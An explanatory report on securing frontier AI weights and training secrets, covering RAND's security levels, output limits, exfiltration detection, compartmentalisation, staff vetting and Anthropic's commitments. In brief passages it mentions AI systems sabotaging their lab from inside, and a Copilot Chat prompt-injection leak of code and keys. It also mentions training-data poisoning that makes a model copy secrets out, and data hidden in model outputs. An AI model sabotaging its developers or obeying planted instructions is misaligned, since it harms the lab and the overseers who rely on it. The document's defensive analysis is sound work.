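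Distillation may be becoming less useful as an alternative to stealing weights. The three agencies advised labs to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers or switch them to a weaker model. The more often this works, the less a foreign developer can trust the answers it buys, and the more attractive the weights become. If a lab kept its best model internal, outsiders couldn't distill it at all. So even if no state has stolen weights so far, that may only be because states and companies could get enough without them, and a surge inside a lab would remove that alternative.

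## What would it take to protect the weights from a top-priority operation?

During a surge, a lab would have to protect its newest weights from an OC5 operation while still using them. It couldn't simply lock them away, because it might have thousands of copies of the model doing research every day. In a 2024 study, RAND set out in detail how a lab might protect weights that are in use, but concluded that nobody could yet do so against the strongest attackers.

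### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were security specialists in government national security jobs, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers used these interviews and published records to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights. They looked for evidence that each one had worked against a real system. Where they found none, they kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

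The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, getting into data or networks by eavesdropping or other unusual means, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. A lab has to defend against all nine, because even the best protection against hackers won't stop a bribed engineer.

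The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers circulated draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The published scores are a rounded "center of mass" of these opinions, not a calculated average. The researchers disregarded an expert's score only when real cases contradicted it.

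They then used the scores to assign each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it defends against. If crime syndicates scored 1 and state agencies scored 3, for example, the defence would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors fit this pattern because they are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against any of the eight. The researchers also adjusted the levels by judgment, mainly to make defences overlap.

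RAND thought its assessments might well understate the danger. Its list of attack methods could not include those known only to attackers, and most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undetected for years. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state. A lab whose own government might raid or hack it would be much harder to protect.

### SL3: fewer people, narrower access

At SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, a lab keeps its weights in a few central places, and no employee can simply open or copy the file. RAND suggests three ways for people to work with the weights instead:

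- They can use a reviewed program that does one narrow job, such as accepting a question and returning the model's answer.
- They can run their own code beside the weights, in an environment that limits how much data comes out, for instance to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year.
- They can work freely on a network with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

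Under these rules no more than 100 people can use the output-limited environment, 50 can work on the isolated network and 20 can copy the weights. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number of employees from 50 to 20 would raise the chance that all of them are trustworthy from 36 to 67 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one is not. The lab therefore also has to limit what each trusted person can do.

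At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Staff who can reach the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The security team has at least two dozen members or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and the lab hires outside experts to attack its systems using real employee credentials. It also trains staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

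These restrictions would affect researchers' daily work. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so a lab at SL3 would have to rebuild those tools or confine them to the isolated room. Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

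### SL4: protection in hardware

Leading state agencies have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 a lab stops relying on software for its most important protections. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines with only a few outside connections. Each connection runs through simple, specialised hardware that can pass on requests to the model but cannot run other programs. Limited-capacity cables or similar hardware restrict how much data can leave, and the monitoring system stores its logs on equipment that prevents anyone from editing them.

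SL4 also calls for confidential computing. A lab can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the computer may then be able to read them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area. The key never leaves that area, which runs only code that the lab has checked and signed. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. But RAND warned in 2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production on AI chips, and that existing versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

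The costs at SL4 go well beyond equipment:

- Ordinary cloud services probably could not meet the requirements.
- Popular machine-learning software probably would not pass the security review either, because it depends on too many outside components.
- Staff would have to leave their phones outside sensitive areas.
- Any change to the code that controls access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people had time to spot a malicious one.
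- The lab would vet its investors, in case one of them pressed it to weaken its security.
- The security team would have about 100 members, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking groups, and could veto product decisions.

### How much could leak through a limited connection?

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Most defences work only against attacks that someone has anticipated, but a limit on output also works against unanticipated ones, provided the limit itself holds.

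Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and an intruder can get 10 gigabytes a day past the defences. Copying all the weights would take 200 days. In that time, a lab running at five times the ordinary pace would make about 33 months' worth of progress, and it would probably have replaced the model before the intruder finished.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, because a reduced or partial copy may still work well. On that assumption, the 200 days become 20 or fewer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise treats compression as a reason for tighter limits. The table applies the same reasoning to RAND's suggested limits and assumes the thief could use a lab's entire allowance.

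| Limit on output | Allowed per year, for a 2-terabyte model | Time to copy the full file | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day (illustration) | 3,650 gigabytes | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1 per cent of the weights a year (SL3, one option) | 20 gigabytes | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (SL4) | 100 gigabytes | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 600 gigabytes | 40 months | 4 months |

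The SL5 limit looks strangely loose because it is a fixed amount and covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs that several people have inspected and approved. A lab at SL5 must also meet the SL4 limit on its continuous connections. Still, 50 gigabytes a month would be generous for a 2-terabyte model, so a lab would do better to set the limit in proportion to the model's size.

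Limiting output is difficult because a model in use has to send out answers. At about four bytes per token, the 26 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude come to 104 gigabytes. That is slightly more than a 2-terabyte model at a single SL4 site could send out in a year, so one customer would have used up the site's entire allowance. The lab could open more sites, but an intruder with access to several could combine what leaked from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not get in the way of legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both sides could be right about different models, since a limit would be hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of users but much easier for an internal model with a few hundred.

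A lab could compress the model's answers and then lower the limit on outgoing data, because text compresses well and weights generally do not. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests putting a weaker model between the strongest one and its users. The weaker model would write the full answer and ask the stronger one only short questions, whose replies take very little data.

A lab can also check whether the responses leaving a server are ones the model would plausibly have produced, in case someone has hidden stolen data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with output limits, which it says Anthropic already uses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version of the check that can run after every response without accumulating false alarms. Across four models, it quickly caught the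 cruder attempts to hide data. It missed some subtler ones within 250 responses, but those carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, even a 200-gigabyte partial copy would take more than 50 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times what MiniMax may have collected. A password or a short description of a training method would get through much sooner, so these checks protect weights far better than they protect small secrets.

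### SL5: isolation and sealed hardware

At SL5, a lab can store its weights in two ways. It can keep them on a network with no outside connections, which RAND expected labs to use for training and much of their research. Or it can seal them inside a tamper-proof module that runs and fine-tunes the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expected labs to use these modules to run finished models for customers and their own staff.

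This idea is based on the hardware security module, a device that holds a secret key and uses it without revealing it. Organisations that vouch for websites' identities keep their most important keys in such devices. RAND judged that a version for AI would be far more robust than its other proposals, because no employee or group of employees could take the weights out. But a frontier model is much larger than a key and may be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND's researchers knew of no working version and left many design questions open, including how to copy a model from one module to another and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights through repeated fine-tuning.

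The rest of SL5 resembles the protection of highly classified government secrets. Armed guards watch the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source, such as a national security agency, and accepts outside hardware only on the advice of a similarly trusted source. Senior executives and people who handle sensitive material have bodyguards and counterintelligence support to make them harder for a foreign service to threaten. If the system fails, it stays down until engineers can repair it within the security rules, and if they lose an encryption key, the data cannot be recovered.

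### Why eight layers may not be enough

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should still hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they treat the whole system as having failed.

If each layer of defence fails half the time and an attacker has to get through all of them, four layers let through 6.25 per cent of attempts (0.5⁴) and eight let through about 0.4 per cent. Mediocre defences can therefore add up to a very good one, but only if their failures are independent.

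One insider can undo that independence. An administrator who can approve code, switch off monitoring and issue door passes has turned three layers into one. A flaw in a component that several layers share would have the same effect. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of finding a person or flaw that opens every layer at once, and otherwise has to beat the layers one by one. With eight layers, the chance of success is then

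0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^8 = 5.4 per cent.

| Layers | One attempt, independent layers | Ten attempts | One attempt, with the shared weakness | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 94% | 29% | 97% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6.25% | 48% | 11% | 69% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 4% | 5% | 42% |

If the layers share a weakness, a hundred of them would protect the weights hardly better than eight. The lab would gain much more by making sure that no single person, supplier or piece of software could get an attacker through every layer. Many of RAND's most inconvenient rules serve this purpose, including those that require several people to approve any copying of the weights and those that keep some monitoring systems hidden from most employees.

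### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It had left out any measure that required novel research, but some of the equipment needed did not exist, and it thought labs would probably need help from the national security community.

Two years later the SL5 Task Force published a first attempt at detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as a non-profit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The contributors thanked include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse every part of the text. The standard is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automating its AI research, which is also when a surge would be largest.

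The proposed design puts the lab's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", areas that hold the weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Each enclave sits in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. To stay within that limit, an AI researcher could work inside an enclave and send out a plan for an experiment, which machines on the wider network would carry out. The lab could further reduce the data sent out by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

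This design avoids the conflict between limiting output and serving millions of customers by keeping customers off the network. RAND had hoped that sealed modules would let a lab sell access to a model while protecting it at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues allow training, research and internal use, but not public access. They argue that as AI automates research, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from the work it does inside the lab. A lab could accept this restriction for an internal model during a surge, but it would need other products to pay its bills.

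The design also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because enclaves aren't allowed to connect directly to each other. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted discs or drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under this rule. They are unsure whether any long-distance connection can resist a leading state, even if the data is encrypted twice, by devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

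Personnel may be harder to secure than cables. The standard sorts staff into five tiers, and only those in the highest may enter the protected areas without an escort. At least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government security clearance, but don't know whether it is strong enough. A company investigating its employees lacks a government's powers and secret information, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can watch them. The standard also leaves open how to screen people who are not American citizens.

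Chip security has improved but is still not enough to stop a top-priority operation. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than anything RAND could examine, some of the main protections still depend on a secure part of the computer's ordinary processor, so the AI chip can't fully defend itself if that processor's security fails. Commercial chipmakers also don't claim to protect against physical attack. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the dependence on the ordinary processor, but it isn't a product that labs can buy in bulk.

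*AI Security Priorities* surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society about what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, but the products they disclose do not include such hardware. The ranking suggests that in July 2026 experts still thought both technologies needed more work.

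Version 0.1 of the standard covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, and does not yet specify how much data an enclave may release. It also requires labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, although by its own account no existing method can reliably find the ones a sophisticated opponent would plant. The labs now have a much clearer plan for SL5 than they had in 2024, but it does not overturn RAND's conclusion.

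### Could anything stop an OC5 operation?

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would most damage productivity and the lab's open culture.

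The public record makes the most optimistic view hard to believe. Intruders and leakers have got secrets out of several American intelligence agencies, and a foreign operation penetrated Iran's nuclear programme. These organisations had invested heavily in security and had strong reasons to go well beyond what SL3 requires. But the record is weaker evidence for pessimism than it appears, because failed operations against well-defended targets rarely become public. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether such operations succeed 10% or 90% of the time.

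In an exchange on an online forum, one participant wanted labs to have "state-proof" security, which they defined as an 80 to 90 per cent chance of resisting, for two years, a Chinese operation to steal the weights that ranked among the country's three most important cyberattacks of the year. They thought SL5 would provide roughly this. A critic who had once worked in formal security replied that no lab could expect to protect a file in daily use from such an effort for that long. The critic added that RAND's measures did not cover many standard espionage techniques, and that the only sure protection was not to create the file.

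The critic initially took "top three" to mean the top three priorities of the whole Chinese state, comparable to keeping the government in power. The other participant explained that they meant an OC5 operation as RAND defines it, a much smaller effort. The critic accepted this definition but still thought two years of protection was too much to expect.

The layer calculation shows how two informed people can disagree so completely. If eight layers are independent, ten attempts over the two years would have a 4 per cent chance of success, well below the target of 10 to 20 per cent. If each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single person or flaw that defeats every layer, the figure rises to 42 per cent, far above the target. These figures are invented, but the answer depends on how often one weakness defeats every defence, which outsiders cannot measure.

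A surge helps the lab in one respect, because a model that it replaces within months does not need two years of protection. But an intruder who stays hidden in the network can steal the replacement too, so the lab still has to keep its defences intact for as long as it stays ahead.

The critic's other objection was that no organisation would actually adopt the measures. In their experience, clients who asked for the highest level of assurance refused to do what it required, then put in something much weaker and called it equivalent. Even RAND's original SL5 allows some outside connections to the "completely isolated" network for critical production work, and the critic saw this as the start of the same process. Thiergart and colleagues ban external connections outright, which answers that complaint on paper. But they would let a lab's own security chief certify that its buildings meet the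 standard, and they list as an open question whether this self-certification provides any real assurance.

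## Why are algorithmic secrets harder to protect than weights?

From SL2 upwards, RAND expects labs to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. A lab at SL5 could also keep its weights on an isolated network and control how much data leaves that network. A lab can't confine its training methods in the same way, because its staff write them down, discuss them and still remember them when they leave work.

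### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their 2026 study mainly on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part asynchronously, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Participants gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each category of attacker could carry out each attack and whether various defences would work. The researchers combined these judgments into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

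A high score therefore probably means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, which is different from an estimate of how often it would succeed. Readers also can't compare the attacks in detail, because the appendix that should contain the full scores covers another subject.

The panel knew more about security than about AI research. Three of its 20 members specialised in human intelligence (getting secrets by recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people), and eight worked in security engineering or leadership. RAND listed only one as an AI researcher. So the study is probably more reliable on how spies would work than on how much the defences would slow a research team.

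The researchers ended up with 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from the earlier study of weights and added six that matter because people can communicate ideas:

- getting an employee to reveal a secret in what seems to be an ordinary conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- learning secrets from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
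- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting an AI model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place where the attacker can get them.

Only the last of these has to involve the lab's computers. Some listening techniques don't even need a microphone. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, including a crisp packet, that vibrated slightly as people spoke nearby.

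### What makes a secret easy to lose

A method's exposure depends largely on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. One person can memorise a short idea but not a large engineering system, and each person who needs a method might leak it. Outsiders can partly work out a model's architecture from its answers and the time it takes to produce them, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

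Some of the most valuable methods are the easiest to pass on, as the attention mechanism shows. Dario Amodei gave another example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Around 2019, he and some colleagues at OpenAI realised that AI systems with relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of tasks when given more data and computing power. It took many experiments to establish this, but a rival could have learned it from one sentence. OpenAI later published the finding, which has shaped the industry ever since.

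At the same event, in March 2025, Amodei said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* adds that he assumed some attempts to steal sensitive information had already succeeded. He had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking the government for help, and the $100 million was a round figure rather than a measurement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that current and former lab researchers generally believed experts could pass on some of the most valuable methods in a ten-minute conversation.

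A limit on outgoing data does little to protect algorithmic secrets because they are so small. Suppose a 500-word description of a training method takes up 3 kilobytes. For a 2-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 limit allows 100 gigabytes of outgoing data a year, enough for about 33 million copies of the description. Even a training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code might take up only 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights. That code would be hard to pass on in conversation, but a hacker could copy it in seconds.

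Checking a model's answers for hidden data helps more, but not enough. Such checks can miss data hidden at 0.03 bits per token, and at that rate a thief could smuggle out the 500-word description in about 400 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

A spy can also save a rival a lot of work by reporting what failed. If a lab spent three months on an idea, the useful secret may be just that it didn't work. Someone could pass that on without copying a file, and an employee who mentioned it might not think of it as secret.

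### Why the experts worried most about people

The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They were concerned about bribery, blackmail, seduction and planted job candidates, but also about employees who reveal secrets unintentionally. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and a foreign agent at a conference dinner can ask the same questions as a curious colleague. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

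The experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, getting information from former employees and tampering with open-source software that a lab uses. These routes work mostly because the defender makes a mistake, so an attacker doesn't need much skill.

A state would probably need an OC4 or OC5 operation to copy the weights of a well-defended model, but it might learn a training method by talking to someone who recently left the lab. It could then save its best specialists for the weights. Linwei Ding took files about Google's supercomputers over many months, and no court has established that a state helped him.

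### A researcher's day at ISL3, ISL4 and ISL5

The two lowest insight security levels, ISL1 and ISL2, are mostly normal good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. The higher levels would change how researchers work and, eventually, how they live.

| Part of working life | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Company devices only; no USB drives | Phones and watches stay outside some research areas; no Wi-Fi where people work on secrets | As at ISL4 |
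| Place of work | No specific limit | A few approved offices | Secured company premises only |
| AI coding assistants | No specific ban | None that send data to outside companies | As at ISL4 |
| Travel | No specific limit | Approval needed in advance for some trips | Restricted, and banned for some staff or destinations |
| Private life | Background screening | Staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the lab reviews some of their public posts | Staff may have to live on or near the site |

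At ISL3, a researcher's work would be much the same but more awkward. The lab would block or limit screenshots, printing and copying text into unapproved programs. Researchers would have to lock away their notes and clear the whiteboards, and the lab would check their desks at random. Software would track each person's usual behaviour and raise an alert if they suddenly opened unfamiliar files. Many defence contractors already work under similar rules.

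At ISL4, staff would discuss the most sensitive methods only in soundproof rooms, and the lab could search their bags when they left secure areas. A security team would compare records of building entries, travel, meetings and communications to look for suspicious patterns. People in powerful technical roles would have to take holidays, so that whoever covered for them might notice misuse.

The lab would also set "canary traps" by giving different people or teams slightly different versions of a secret document. If one version turned up outside, the lab would know whose copy had leaked. This could backfire in research, where a small change to a training recipe may ruin an experiment. The lab would have to vary only details that don't affect the result, or warn honest researchers without also warning the spy.

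ISL5 would extend the rules to private conversations. Staff could discuss protected methods only inside approved secure areas, so a researcher who had an idea on the train could not call a colleague about it. Access would be limited to people cleared under one country's system, such as Americans with US clearances, and they could not routinely share the methods with foreign colleagues. These rules are closer to those at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project than to those at a software company, and Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

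The experts disagreed about whether all this was worthwhile. Some with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds questioned expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a state. Both sides generally agreed that strict security would help but would be very costly. They differed over whether an AI lab's methods were valuable enough to justify the cost. A capability surge would make it easier to argue that they are.

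### Why compartmentalisation is so costly in AI research

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that no one person or system has all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main defence for algorithmic secrets, because a lab can't lock every secret in one place. In their example, a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, chooses training data. Another team has found a way to train models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

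In a lab with no compartments, a researcher who needs to know about another team's recipe asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary of how the data affect the recipe. At ISL3, the two teams have code names, and a researcher on the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary goes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the teams have never exchanged information before.

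At ISL4, two people have to approve the summary, and the lab marks it so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to her. Her computer also tracks any document she derives from it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the other team. Her request goes through an administrator. Two researchers and a security officer handle the reply, and then staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

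Dividing a secret between teams can protect it very well. Suppose a training recipe has four parts that are useless separately, and a foreign intelligence service has a 30 per cent chance of recruiting someone in each of four teams. If every team knows the whole recipe, the service has a 76 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.7⁴). If each team knows only one part, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴). This assumes that the recruitment attempts are independent and that nobody at the top knows all four parts. The second condition is hard to meet in a company whose leaders have to decide what to build.

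Compartmentalisation loses its benefit if one part of the secret is valuable by itself. A lab can separate a new architecture from a data-cleaning method, but it can't usefully divide an idea that fits in two sentences. It can keep such an idea within one team, but a foreign intelligence service would still need to recruit only one member of that team to get it.

Compartments slow research most when progress depends on combining ideas from several teams, as it often does in AI. The best architecture may depend on the data, and both may depend on how the chips exchange information. With four compartments, there are six pairs of teams that might need to exchange ideas, and with ten there are 45. If each exchange takes two working days instead of a few minutes, a question with five rounds of follow-up takes two weeks. A lab moving at five times the ordinary pace would normally make ten ordinary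 weeks of progress in that time.

Some useful exchanges would never happen under an approval process, because neither researcher would know to ask for them. Dr Chen can request a summary only because she already suspects that the recipe depends on the data. In an open lab, she might also hear about an unexpected result at lunch and realise that it explained one of her own.

### The dispute over vetting and foreign-born staff

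If people are the main risk, a lab has to decide whom to trust. In a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris argue for much stricter vetting on counter-intelligence grounds. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. They argue that China's Ministry of State Security systematically targets people of Chinese ethnicity, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. According to their sources, this pressure may begin with limits on a relative's career or medical care and go as far as imprisonment.

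One proposal is for labs to ask detailed questions about family and past travel, monitor staff communications, and inspect personal phones and laptops. It also calls for an executive order that would let labs dismiss people based on background checks without being sued.

Much of their evidence comes from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't check it. For example, a former official told them that a power cut near the University of California, Berkeley, had panicked Chinese students because they could not make a compulsory check-in with their handlers. The official's colleagues apparently heard this from a student who helped run the dormitory. The story may be true, but it is third-hand and doesn't involve AI labs. The general claim that Beijing puts pressure on people through their families is much more plausible than any estimate of how many lab employees are affected.

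Critics of this approach point to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. It led to spying convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding links to China rather than with stealing anything, and several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the MIT professor Gang Chen in January 2022.

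The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he concluded that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. A lab that repeated the mistake could face discrimination claims and would probably discourage Chinese-born employees from reporting approaches by foreign agents.

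It could also hand talent to its rival. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because they suspected him of being a communist. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile development.

Nationality is a poor basis for excluding employees. Suppose 600 of a lab's 3,000 employees are Chinese nationals, and two of those 600 are spies. Excluding all 600 would remove the two spies along with 598 people who have done nothing wrong. Those 598 would leave knowing the lab's methods, and some would need jobs in China. The policy would also do nothing about an American who sells secrets or talks too freely. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, two spies whom RAND cites as examples of recruitment, were Americans with security clearances.

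Harris and Harris call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI and don't propose a ban. They admit that their measures would slow research, and they want a better way to clear and hire foreign experts. ISL5 would be harsher on foreign staff than their plan. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether ethnicity should make someone a suspect. A lab can ask everyone with access to its best methods about debts, foreign contacts and threatened relatives, and help those who are under pressure. Employees are more likely to report a threat if they expect protection instead of dismissal.

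### What happens when AI does the research?

A surge could reduce the risk from insiders if fewer people needed to know the lab's methods. If each person has a 98 per cent chance of being trustworthy, to use Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that all 200 members of a research group are trustworthy is about 2 per cent. For a group of ten it is 82 per cent. But each of the ten would know much more, and a foreign service could concentrate its efforts on them. In 2026, METR found that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, so the know-how remained spread among many people.

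AI systems can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may include a secret technique in its answer to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak private source code and access keys.

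A lab could keep the full record of its research agents' work, including failed experiments, on a few guarded servers, much as it stores weights. But an intruder who reached those servers would find in one place what a spy once had to collect from dozens of people. The intruder might not even have to copy the whole record, because an agent with access to it could summarise the ten best discoveries in a few pages, small enough to get past any practical limit on outgoing data.

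AI might also reduce the drawbacks of compartments. An agent could read two teams' work and write Dr Chen's summary in minutes, without any person learning both secrets. It might also spot a connection that neither team had thought to ask about. But the agent would have access to every compartment, and so would an attacker who could control it.

Weights and methods would also become harder to separate. If a lab trained a model on its own research, the weights might contain some of its secret techniques. If the model had done most of that research, a thief who copied it could probably use it to rediscover others. Harris and Harris therefore consider that training techniques may be just as critical as weights, but only until AI does most of the research.

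## How secure are the leading labs now?

No independent auditor appears to have published a test of any leading lab against RAND's security levels. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence: the companies' promises, reviews of those promises, estimates by people who deal with the labs' security teams, and publicly known security failures. A lab may be more secure than its promises suggest, or it may not be keeping them.

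### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and gave Anthropic's the highest score.

The policy rests on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which combines measures that stop customers from getting help with weapons with a security standard for the model weights. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

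Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a security standard meant to stop criminal hackers, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, "sophisticated insiders", or employees working under a state's control. On RAND's scale, the standard covers most of OC3 and none of OC4, since an OC4 operation is a planned campaign against a chosen target.

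Anthropic had widened its exclusion of insiders that same month. The exclusion had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic explained the change by citing the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The first was that many people with modest technical skills might use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and said few employees were capable of stealing a model. The second danger was AI that automates research. There, Anthropic worried mainly that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside.

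These reasons don't apply to espionage, though they make sense for those dangers. A foreign intelligence service needs only one copy of the weights, and it would try to recruit the few employees who could take one. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders with legitimate access, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment than SL3 on this point.

The controls themselves look closer to SL3. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned security measures and said many were already in place. Employees would no longer have standing access to the model weights. Anyone who needed temporary access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that didn't require direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights on its network to expose intruders, and to sweep its offices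 for listening devices. It would restrict access to training techniques by role, which would give its algorithmic secrets some protection.

### What changed in 2026

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter protections if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had also promised to pause development if it could not introduce those protections in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors.

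Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) appears only in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The table adds the closest RAND attacker category to each promise.

| What AI can do | What Anthropic promises by itself | What it recommends for the industry |
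|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better (most of OC3) | Precautions against opportunistic theft (roughly OC2) |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | ASL-3 protections or better, for more kinds of misuse (most of OC3) | Security roughly in line with SL4 (OC4) |
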